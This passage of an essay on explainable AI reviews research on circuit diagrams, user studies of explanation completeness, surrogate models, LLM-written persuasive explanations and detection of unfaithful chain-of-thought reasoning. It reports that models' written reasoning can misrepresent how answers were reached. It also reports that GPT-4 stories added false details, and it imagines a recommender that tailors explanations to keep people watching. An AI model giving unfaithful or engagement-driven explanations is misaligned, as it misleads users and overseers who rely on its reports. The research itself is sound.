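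A replacement network can also match the model's outputs while hiding the model's steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders spanning several layers turned a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. Researchers may not always need a replacement network, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary neurons of dense models can describe circuits as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders.

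### Who can read the diagram

The quotation circuit has only 9 edges, but most people would still struggle to read it because they would need to know what queries, keys and residual channels are, and how positive and negative weights combine. In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, the description of the parts is short, but the one connecting them to concepts a layperson already has is long. Gao and colleagues interpreted their circuits themselves, so their results show that specialists can understand some circuits, but not how much training a reader needs.

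OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains, in terms almost anyone can follow, that the model remembers which quotation mark opened the string and uses it again at the end. This explanation is true of the task and enough for someone who wants to know roughly what the model does. But an engineer could not use it to find the channel that holds the quote type, or to learn that the same components have 32 other connections.

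Short labels for single neurons also leave out a lot. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that looked like a detector of speech verbs, such as "said" and "whispered". They studied the 20 of its 86 nonzero input weights that had the largest effects. Some of these weights made the neuron more active on speech verbs, but others made it less active on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven responded to punctuation. The label "speech-verb detector" covers only the first group.

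A plausible summary of the bracket circuit, "The model counts how deeply the list is nested", would mislead readers into expecting correct answers however long the list is. "The model averages the opening brackets over the text so far, so it can get long lists wrong" is nearly as short and makes the error clear. Writing the second summary required understanding the circuit and realising that the difference between counting and averaging would matter to a user.

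## What people without technical training can follow

The third premise of the dilemma is that only experts can follow an explanation about as complex as the system it explains. The computer scientist Ed Felten similarly argues that specialists understand some algorithms well, but that these algorithms are too complex for a layperson to understand clearly. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count his claim among the clearest statements of the problem. Researchers can test this claim by giving people without technical training a detailed explanation and checking what they learn from it.

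In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues split faithfulness into soundness (how much of an explanation is true) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers).

### A music recommender explained in four ways

The researchers recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and built a program that recommended songs to each of them in two stages.

1. The participant names five artists. The program searches the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes are closest, and picks the 20 other artists those people play most.
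2. The program trains 100 decision trees to tell the favourite songs of similar listeners from those of dissimilar listeners, using features such as tempo, loudness and key. The trees then judge 500 popular songs by the 20 artists, and the program recommends the eight it is most certain about.

The second stage is a forest much like the second lender's. Participants listened to their songs with a set of paper sheets in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it. Everyone had a list of the features the program could use. The other sheets differed between four groups:

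| Group | Reasons for each song | Similar listeners shown | Program's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | One tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound only | Sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Complete only | One feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

To lower soundness for the medium group, the researchers trained a single surrogate tree to reproduce the forest's predictions on the training songs and presented that tree as the program's reasoning. For the complete-only group, they did the same with a tree limited to one feature. A participant in that group might read that the program had picked a song for its danceability, when it had used 100 trees and seven features. Commercial recommenders give similar one-line reasons.

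The researchers scored each person's mental model, meaning their picture of how the program worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group given full explanations produced three of the four best scores, and only people in that group correctly described how the program chose songs. Most of the group given medium explanations scored near the bottom, and the sound-only group did about as badly. The complete-only group had the second-highest average. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the full ones to overload people.

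Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. People in the two groups with the most complete explanations correctly named 5.5 features on average, against 4.3 in the other groups, and wrongly named 4.6, against 6.3. Detailed sheets about the trees also raised questions. People in the full and sound-only groups expressed 7.0 gaps in their understanding on average, against 3.3 in the other two groups. The 7.0 average combines two groups, so it does not show whether the flow chart helped to answer the questions.

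In another result, fewer people understood how the program chose artists as soundness rose. This seems to count against soundness, but the study's design may explain it, because everyone in the low-soundness group had the flow chart that covered that step, while only half of the people in the high-soundness groups did.

The one-feature explanations received the three lowest trust scores. One participant could not understand why the program kept using loudness and never energy. She was right to be suspicious, but she could see the pattern only because she had several songs to compare. A loan applicant who receives one letter with one reason has nothing to compare it with.

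No participant understood the program perfectly, and the best score was 8.4. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything it used.

### How far the result goes

The study was designed to be qualitative, and its 17 participants were split into groups of only four or five. It is striking that one group of four earned three of the top four scores, but a different four people might not have done so. The sessions lasted up to two hours, far longer than most people would spend on a song recommendation, and the worst consequence of a mistake was a dull song. People facing more serious consequences might try harder, or they might be too anxious or hurried to read a flow chart.

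The researcher's questions may also have helped, because they made participants account for every song, which nobody asks listeners to do outside the laboratory. Psychologists have found that explaining new material often helps people learn it, and Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers often make participants explain things to themselves and do not acknowledge it.

Even the full explanation left out most of the forest. The sheet for Nirvana's "Breed" reported that 93 of the 100 trees had predicted that the listener would like it, but explained only four trees' predictions, each with a short list of features and the range of values the tree accepted for each feature. The experiment shows that people with no computing background can learn from a much fuller explanation than commercial systems usually offer, but it does not refute the third premise, that they could not follow a fully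 faithful one.

### Teaching people how a system works

A larger experiment suggests that a short lesson can help a lot. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people, only one of them familiar with computer science, an internet radio station that they could adjust to their taste. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using it. About half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured the similarity of two artists by comparing the words people used to describe them.

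Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a certain goal, such as getting more music like the Beatles. The score was

Σ (correctness × confidence),

where correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence ran from 1 to 4 and depended on how many of the possible answers the person could rule out. Someone who was always sure and always wrong would score −24.

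The people who had the extra lesson scored significantly higher, both on the first day and after five days of using the station at home. Those without it did not catch up through practice, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, the same level as the people who had the lesson. The lesson did not make the station feel more demanding to use.

A person taught this lesson with demonstrations, so a printed explanation might work less well. The questions also tested whether people could steer the program, which takes less knowledge than describing its algorithm. But steering may be all a listener needs to do, and 15 minutes of teaching was enough to make people better at it.

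In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues turned their earlier findings into advice for designers, which was to be sound and complete without overwhelming people. They tested it on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The participants had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. For each topic *c*, the program calculated

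P(*c*) × Π P(*w* | *c*),

which is the share of known messages on that topic multiplied by the frequency, within the topic, of each word *w* in the new message. It chose the topic with the larger result.

About half the participants saw an explanation of both parts. A bar chart showed how many messages each topic had, and a word cloud sized each word by how much more common it was in one topic than in the other. These participants could also add words and change each word's importance. The rest could only label messages. On a later test of how the program would sort new messages and why, the participants who had seen the explanations scored 52% higher.

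Part of that gain may have come from adjusting the words, or from a chart of important words that only this group had during the test. The study also did not vary soundness and completeness separately, so it does not replicate the four-way comparison. The designers simplified the program itself, starting it with only ten words, so that a sound and complete explanation would be short enough not to overwhelm people. They had found that using up to 50 words made the program no more accurate.

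Other experiments have found problems with longer explanations. Lage and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people found it harder to reproduce a house-price model's predictions when the explanation was longer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with 100 people, who answered more slowly and were less satisfied when given larger explanations.

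These results are compatible with Kulesza and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A reader predicting a price has to do every step of the calculation correctly, so each extra term adds a chance of error. Describing how a recommender works requires knowing its parts and how they fit together, and readers guess at any part the explanation leaves out. Such guesses probably caused some of the mistakes in the medium and sound-only groups. The third premise is therefore most plausible when following an explanation means working out a complex system's exact output by hand, although experts would also struggle to do that for a hundred trees.

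### Two kinds of expertise

In the third premise, "expert" could mean someone who knows machine learning or someone who knows the subject the system deals with. An engineer at a lender may understand forests but not lending, and the reverse may be true of a loan officer. Some people know both subjects, but most applicants know neither.

Research often blurs these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that most studies recruit non-experts, even when the system is for professionals such as doctors. It also found that most studies report too little about participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis for readers to compare the results. Many of the measures of understanding collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) are questions about whether an explanation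 was easy to understand, and few test whether people understood it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) covers both experts and laypeople, but its questionnaire measured how well participants felt they understood the explanations, and the differences between groups were small.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested how well people actually understood explanations for QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from details such as age, smoking and symptoms. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, and each saw the same two kinds of feature attribution.

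The simpler method, Occlusion-1, gives each detail the score

*f*(patient) − *f*(patient with that detail set to a healthy baseline),

where *f* is the estimated risk. One fictional patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, had an estimated risk of 31.9%. Difficulty swallowing scored 30.8 percentage points, which means that without it her estimated risk would have been about 1%. The other method, SHAP, averages a detail's effect over many combinations of the other details.

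Most people could identify which detail mattered most, with 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students getting this right for at least three of their four patients. The researchers then asked what the percentages meant and offered four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Although the previous page had stated the correct description in similar words, the reported odds imply that members of the public chose it only about 24% of the time for Occlusion-1 and 32% for SHAP. The medical students chose it about 39% of the time for Occlusion-1 and 24% for SHAP. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than chance.

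One of the wrong descriptions was that each percentage is the detail's share of the predicted risk. That can't be right, because the five scores that raised the fictional patient's risk add up to about 111 points, more than three times the risk itself. A doctor or patient who believed this would badly misjudge what would happen if one symptom were absent.

Both groups rated their own understanding between about 5.5 and 6.8 out of 10. Medical knowledge seems to have helped only a little, probably because the question was about how the explanation worked, not about cancer. The students' average age was 22, and experienced doctors might do better. Participants had to answer from memory on a new page, so the test may have been harder than using the explanation would be.

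### Misreadings that come with training

Knowing about AI can itself lead people to make mistakes. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students taking a university AI course with 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each move, and the third displayed numbers without labels.

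The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was. They could show which move the program rated highest but not why. The AI students found this robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find and repair faults, even when they did not know what the numbers were. Some people without AI training also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

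Both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. But another program had produced those reasons by imitating what a person might say while making the same moves, so the ranking shows that the reasons seemed plausible and is not evidence that they were faithful. The study did not test understanding. It does show that trained readers can overestimate an explanation they cannot interpret, so a developer's own impression is a poor guide to whether an explanation works.

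Training in machine learning does sometimes help. The 2025 review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* mentions a study in which explanations improved only machine-learning experts' understanding of how a model learned. This fits the third premise, but a loan applicant or patient would rarely ask how a model learned.

A person's knowledge can also vary from one question to the next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), researchers asked people to judge a language model's answers to problems and to say whether they could solve each problem themselves. People who already knew the solution did very well with just a summary of the model's reasoning. Those who thought they might solve it with more time did best with an explanation that gave points for and against the answer. People who could not solve it did better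 with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. These results show how well people spotted wrong answers, not whether they understood how the model worked.

Experts in a subject may also want more detail than other people do. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) suggest in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one, and that anyone may prefer a fuller explanation when there is time to read it, as when deciding on a loan. They offer no experiment to support this, but Lage and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found larger models easier to interpret in some cases. A loan officer who sees a model with no line for income may reasonably distrust it, however easy it is to read. But a list of factors served the Colorado social workers, who knew their subject well and had only minutes per case,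 better than the whole model.

### When people prefer a fuller explanation

Psychologists have found a similar mixture of preferences for explanations in general. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* describes two experiments with opposite results. In one, Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo studied cases such as two sick plants, one with too little sun and the other with too little water, both growing in soil of an unusual colour. Children and adults tend to blame the soil, because it accounts for both plants with a single cause. Five-year-olds who were asked to explain what they saw favoured the single cause more strongly than those who were not.

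Zemla, Sloman and colleagues used real questions, such as why college tuition has risen, from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. Participants rated the more complex answers higher, whether the complexity came from several causes or from detail.

Zemla and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on whether each cause is enough by itself to produce the effect. If two independent causes would each produce an effect half the time, together they produce it 75% of the time, so mentioning the second makes the effect easier to understand. If the first cause always produces the effect, the second adds nothing. The experiments also differed in their participants and subject matter, so this is only a possible reason.

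If it is right, a lender that refuses everyone with a late payment can satisfy an applicant by mentioning the late payment. But if the lender uses a random forest, in which each feature only shifts some of the votes, a letter that gives one reason may seem inadequate even to applicants who know nothing about random forests. This may be why some participants distrusted the one-feature song explanations.

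But people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of how well they understand it. In Zemla and colleagues' experiment, answers that seemed to come from an expert also got higher ratings, so people may rate a long explanation highly partly because it sounds knowledgeable. In Rago and colleagues' study, members of the public felt they understood the simpler attributions better as text than as a chart, but the study found no evidence that people were better at identifying the meaning of the simpler attributions than the meaning of SHAP's.

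## When a simplified explanation informs and when it misleads

The fourth premise of the dilemma is that simplifying an explanation makes it less faithful to the system, and that this defeats the explanation's purpose. An explanation can be unfaithful because it leaves something out (a loss of completeness) or because it contains something false (a loss of soundness).

Suppose the second lender's forest of a hundred trees takes some account of age. If the lender tells a refused borrower that her late payment and high balance counted against her, the explanation is true but incomplete. If the lender shows her a small surrogate tree that uses only late payments and balances, and says this is how it decides, the explanation is false, because the forest also uses age and may treat a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same record differently.

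A true but incomplete explanation can still mislead. A borrower who reads about two factors may conclude that age played no part, just as many people in Xuan and colleagues' study drew conclusions that their explanations did not support. The lender can easily prevent this mistake by adding that other factors also counted. A false explanation is harder to defend, but scientists often learn from false models.

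### Useful falsehoods in science

Physicists teach motion with planes that have no friction, and gases with molecules that never affect one another. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Their standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Real molecules attract and repel each other, which the law ignores. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains why it works anyway. Physicists can correct the law by adding terms for the interactions:

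PV = nRT [1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …].

The virial equation adds terms to the ideal gas law, with coefficients B and C that depend on the temperature and on the forces between the molecules. In a thin gas, the amount of gas per unit volume (n/V) is small, so these terms are close to zero. Leaving them out shows a student that the forces hardly matter there, which would be hard to see in the longer equation. At high pressure the forces do matter, and physicists use a different equation.

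Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres and that nitrogen from farms spread much further. The institute later dropped this simplification because it overstated how much of the pollution came from farms. Both models are false, but people used the Dutch one to find out where pollution came from, and the 5-kilometre limit changed the answer.

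Some idealisations distort things that do matter. Fleisher, in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, takes an example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. A vampire bat that fails to find food often gets blood from another bat. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists use a model with an infinite population, asexual reproduction and bats that interact only in pairs. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make it harder to see that sharing is beneficial in the long run. In Potochnik's view, an idealisation can be "radically untrue but nonetheless facilitate understanding". Catherine Elgin, another philosopher Fleisher draws on, likewise holds that the ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though no real molecules match its description.

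These cases suggest that a falsehood in a model is useful if the people using the model know what is false and roughly when it starts to matter, and if the falsehood does not change the answer to their question. The bat model is good for finding out whether sharing can benefit the sharer, but it would be a poor guide to the fate of one small colony.

Some philosophers think that only the true parts of an idealised model add to understanding and that the false parts are merely convenient. Even on this view, a reader has to be able to tell which parts are true.

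### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher uses the comparison with science to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics such as Rudin point out that a surrogate works differently from the model it explains and does not match it perfectly. They conclude that it cannot provide much real understanding. Fleisher accepts both points but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still helps us understand how gases behave.

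He argues that LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum around one decision, has three benefits that good idealisations also have:

- It is simple enough for a person to work through.
- It sets the influence of minor features to zero, which marks them as unimportant. In a picture of a cat, for example, LIME greys out everything but the parts that mattered most.
- It concentrates on small changes to the input, which are the changes a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

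Fleisher treats these benefits as evidence that a simple falsehood is a good idealisation, but he says that this evidence can be outweighed and that a surrogate also has to fit the data and predict well. He concedes that LIME and SHAP may pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. He also accepts that successful uses may be rare for now, but argues that nothing rules them out in principle.

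Whether setting features to zero helps readers depends on what they already know. Physics students know that molecules interact, so they recognise a model that sets the interaction to zero as a deliberate simplification. A borrower who doesn't know how the random forest works has no such background. If a chart gives her income a weight of zero, she will probably think the lender ignores income.

LIME's focus on small changes can also mislead her. It may show income as unimportant because a £1,000 rise would make no difference, even though a £20,000 rise would get her the loan. The chart would be a reasonable guide for someone expecting a small pay rise but a bad one for someone about to change careers.

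Sullivan argues that a surrogate should, like the ideal gas law, distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan finds that counterfactual explanations and the leading feature-attribution methods often fail this standard, and suggests remedies. In one test that Sullivan cites, the best feature-attribution method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time. In another, researchers got LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the feature that mattered most.

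In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez is more hopeful about global surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He compares them to the toy models that scientists use for teaching and exploration, which can be helpful without closely resembling anything. In his view, a person understands an AI system to the extent that they can use it and draw conclusions about it, and a toy surrogate can help a layperson do this. Researchers have to test trees on people to find out how large one can grow before it stops helping.

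Páez points out that a toy model and a full scientific model both describe the same part of the world, whereas a surrogate describes another model. This makes a surrogate easier to check than most scientific models. A lender, or anyone else with access to both models, can run them on the same cases and count the disagreements, but a borrower doesn't have that access.

### What a refused borrower can check

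Suppose the second lender gives refused borrowers a surrogate tree with two questions. The tree predicts refusal for anyone who has a late payment and uses more than half of their credit limit, and approval for everyone else. Its predictions matched the forest's for 950 of 1,000 past applicants. A borrower with one late payment and a balance at 60% of her limit pays the balance down to 40% and applies again.

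By acting on the tree's explanation, she has joined the applicants who have a late payment but a lower balance. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants were in this group, and the forest refused 40 of them. The tree wrongly predicts approval for all 40, which account for most of its 50 errors. Judging by this group, her chance of getting the loan is about 60%, even though the tree agrees with the forest on 95% of all applicants.

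The loan applicant cannot tell from the decision tree that anything is wrong. If the lender calls it a simplified version, she knows that it contains errors but not where they are. The only case she can check is her own refusal, which the tree got right, and this may make her trust it more than she should.

She also cannot tell whether the errors matter for her question. Suppose most of the 40 people were under 30, and the forest refused them partly because of their age. A tree that leaves out age is still good enough for a journalist who wants a rough idea of what drives the lender's decisions. But the omission matters a lot to the borrower if she is 25 and wants to know whether to pay down her balance, or whether her age counted against her.

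Fleisher's defence of LIME does not remove this problem. He says himself that a person who has lost a loan, a job or their freedom has a right to the true moral reasons for the decision. A lender that blames low income for a refusal it made on other grounds fails to respect that right, however well the surrogate works elsewhere.

But the lender could have counted the errors in each group and written: "Of 100 past applicants with a late payment and a balance below half their limit, we accepted 60." That sentence is true and as short as the surrogate's advice. From it, she would know not to rely on a lower balance alone, though she would not know why the other 40 were refused.

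Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. A simplified explanation can serve its purpose if the explainer finds where it fails and tells the reader, or if it fails only on points the reader is not asking about. The premise is much more plausible when readers have to accept a surrogate without checking it, especially one from a company that would rather not reveal its real reasons.

### Useful for what?

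Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, is less worried about false explanations. He argues that an explanation compresses a model and has to leave out more as the model grows, because people can take in only so much. He doesn't expect explanations to keep up with model complexity, but he thinks this matters less than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

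His main example is the theory of epicycles, in which the planets move on small circles whose centres travel around the Earth on larger ones. The theory offered a satisfying explanation and predicted the planets' positions accurately for centuries, although the planets do not go around the Earth. He also describes a person who writes a small program to fix spelling mistakes in a document. The program's dictionary lacks technical terms, so it cannot fix mistakes in them, but she does not mind because she can correct those by hand.

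Sarkar's claim about useful models is narrower than a claim that false explanations are useful. In both of his examples, people could also check the results. Astronomers could compare their predictions with the night sky, and the writer can read her document. An astronomer who used epicycles to work out what the planets orbit would have got the wrong answer, however good the predictions were.

Anyone who defends false but useful explanations has to say what they are useful for and measure whether they achieve it. For people refused a loan, the measure could be how many of those who follow the explanation's advice later get one. For doctors, it could be how often the explanation helps them catch a wrong diagnosis. Without such a measure, "useful" may mean only that people liked the explanation.

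Sarkar's point is stronger for low-stakes everyday uses. He cites interviews and diary studies in which people who used media recommenders and search suggestions rarely wanted an explanation. But he also thinks people always have some aim in giving an explanation, and he imagines a future recommender that learns to explain its choices in whatever way keeps people watching.

### Why testing on people can reward persuasion

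In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) gave an early warning that simplified explanations can mislead, and distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows. For example, a descriptive decision tree of ten levels is the most faithful tree of that depth. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit its readers' preferences, knowledge or expectations.

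People find an explanation easier to understand and trust when it fits what they already believe. If their beliefs about the model are wrong, explanations that repeat the mistake will score better in experiments that ask for their opinion. Researchers then publish the methods that scored best, and others copy them without knowing which features made people prefer them.

Herman suggests making the influence of people's expectations explicit, by adding a term to the formula that a program minimises when it builds an explanation:

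C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)².

The formula sums over a set of cases, and C, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. For example, the cases could be ten loan applications, each with a prediction of 1 for "lend" or 0 for "refuse". The rest of the formula counts disagreements with the model.

| | Disagreements with the model | Disagreements with the user | Total |
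|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive explanation | 1 | 5 | 1 + 5C |
| Persuasive explanation | 3 | 1 | 3 + C |

The persuasive explanation wins whenever C is more than 0.5, even though it is wrong about the model three times as often. Writing the term down at least lets researchers see how much faithfulness they are giving up. In an ordinary experiment, the same preference can affect the result without anyone noticing.

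Herman also suggests working in two steps. A researcher first builds the most faithful explanation possible, such as a tree 40 levels deep, and then cuts it to 10 levels for human readers. Comparing both trees with the model shows how much less faithful the shorter one is.

This is a position paper, with no experiment to show how large the effect is. People also do not always prefer the simplest explanation. Participants in Kulesza and colleagues' study gave their lowest trust scores to one-feature explanations. The warning applies less to tests that ask people to predict the system's next decision. An explanation that confirms a wrong belief will do badly on such a test, as long as the belief leads to the wrong prediction in some of the cases.

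### Stories about feature attributions

Language models have made persuasive explanations much easier to produce. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP scores into short stories. The scores explained predictions by random forests about students' results, football awards and creditworthiness. The researchers gave GPT-4 each feature's value and score, and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covered the most important features and ended with a summary.

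In one survey, 66 members of the public each judged two stories, and in 93.2% of their answers they rated the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction. These participants never saw the SHAP charts, so they had nothing to compare the stories with, although Martens and colleagues report that people found the stories "more convincing". Among 36 data scientists who did see the charts, the figure was 77.8%. Five of them objected that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

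A separate survey measured understanding by asking 68 people four kinds of question about loan applicants, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story about a different applicant.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
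| Make the same lending decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The largest may partly reflect the format, because every story was meant to end with a summary and the task was to choose a summary. The format is less likely to explain the gain in predicting the effect of a change, which is the kind of understanding an applicant needs. The last task had no right answer because it asked participants what they would decide themselves, and the stories did not bring their decisions any closer to the model's.

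The stories also contained mistakes. In a sample story about a man the model refused, GPT-4 wrote that he owned his home, although the data listed him as renting. The man would notice this error, but he would have no way to tell if GPT-4 had exaggerated how much his savings counted.

Another of the surveys shows that an explanation can convince people even when it is not based on information about how the system reached its answer. Martens and colleagues showed 82 people pictures that a model had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. The participants wrote their own explanations for the errors and compared them with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture had changed the model's answer when blurred, 75.4% of responses rated its explanation at least as convincing as the participant's own. When GPT-4 did not have this information, the figure was still 66.8%.

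Even the better-informed stories went beyond the evidence. Blurring a cloud changed the model's answer about the lighthouse, so the cloud affected that answer. GPT-4 added that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch, which is plausible, but blurring the cloud could not test that explanation.

### Decisions and impressions

People may understand an explanation better without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the other three also saw GPT-4o's explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20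 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people were right, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. The increase was weaker for persuasive explanations, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting.

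Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Much of the extra agreement with the AI came from cases where it was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirming. The main results did not support their prediction that more persuasive explanations would make decisions worse.

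The explanations in this experiment were also less closely tied to the system than SHAP scores are. GPT-4o had to give its prediction before explaining it. It writes text in order, so the words of the explanation cannot have helped produce the prediction.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested people's impressions instead. They showed 128 people seven charts and images of the kind that explanation methods produce, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Everyone saw each one once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated their understanding of how the model works and their trust in its prediction from 1 to 5. With the explanation, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools.

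Truss and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improved people's understanding. They acknowledge that logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend that designers also test how well people understand, how well they spot errors and how much they rely on the system. Reading time is another reason for caution, because people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included a six-part explanation, and that difference could be due to chance.

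The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its text about the circuit board included an earlier study's finding that heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Learning this might well make a reader trust a prediction more without helping them understand the heat map any better.

The ratings in this experiment and the 93.2% in Martens and colleagues' survey measure plausibility. They are good evidence that people like explanations in ordinary language, but a false explanation could get the same ratings.

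### A model's own written reasoning

The simplest explanation may be a language model's chain of thought, the ordinary sentences in which many models now work through a problem before answering. A reader needs no training to follow it, and no second model has to translate it. Unlike GPT-4o's explanations in the decision experiment, it comes before the answer and can help produce it.

A model's written reasoning may give a false picture of how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to check for this, one of which is to alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes "the applicant has a late payment" and recommends a refusal. If it still recommends a refusal after a researcher changes the sentence to "the applicant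 has no late payments", the late payment probably did not decide the matter. But a single result like this does not prove that the original reasoning was unfaithful, because the model may have had another reason that was enough for a refusal.

The other way is to have a second language model grade the reasoning. This catches bad arguments, but even a good argument for the right answer may not describe how the first model reached that answer.

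Shen and colleagues try to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal workings:

1. In each sentence, their program picks out words where the model was unsure what to write next.
2. It replaces each of these words, lets the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. It keeps the words with the largest effects.
3. It traces the circuit behind those words.
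4. It draws one graph of how the sentences are related according to the circuits, and another according to the model's representation of the written text. The further apart the two graphs are, the more likely the program considers the reasoning to be unfaithful.

On four sets of already labelled examples, the method did better than the existing detectors it was compared with at sorting faithful examples from unfaithful ones. This result does not measure how often a chat assistant's reasoning is faithful in everyday use, which depends on the assistant and on what people ask it.

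The labels are also uncertain. Nobody can directly observe a model's real reasoning, so the labels rest on visible signs of unfaithfulness. The circuits also come from a replacement network, which may not behave like the original model, as Ladner and Althoff's work shows, so an apparent mismatch may be a fault in the tracing rather than in the written reasoning.

A person who reads a chain of thought is in much the same position as the borrower with the surrogate tree. The sentences are easy to follow, but the reader cannot tell from them which ones had no influence on the answer. A detector could flag those sentences, but this one needs access to the model's internal workings, which users of commercial chat assistants usually do not have.

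## Fitting an explanation to the reader's knowledge, purpose and situation

A short explanation can be enough if it leaves out only what does not matter for the reader's question. The explainer has to know something about the reader to decide what to leave out. Tailoring an explanation means changing its content, detail or wording to suit the reader and their situation.

Moore and Paris say in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991) that an explanation should depend on the reader's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the conversation so far. They worked on expert systems, programs that solve problems using knowledge supplied by specialists. One of their programs advised programmers to replace the command SETQ with SETF, because SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable". The program kept a record of what each user knew and wanted, called a user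 model, and added a definition of "generalized variable" if the record showed that the user did not know the term.

Keeping such a record is difficult. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found that most methods produced explanations for a single imaginary reader, a beginner in some systems and an expert in others. Systems that distinguished between readers generally relied on readers' ratings of themselves, for instance as novice, advanced or expert. Such ratings can be wrong, as they were for the people who missed the lesson in Kulesza and colleagues' radio study.

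### A program that adjusts its detail

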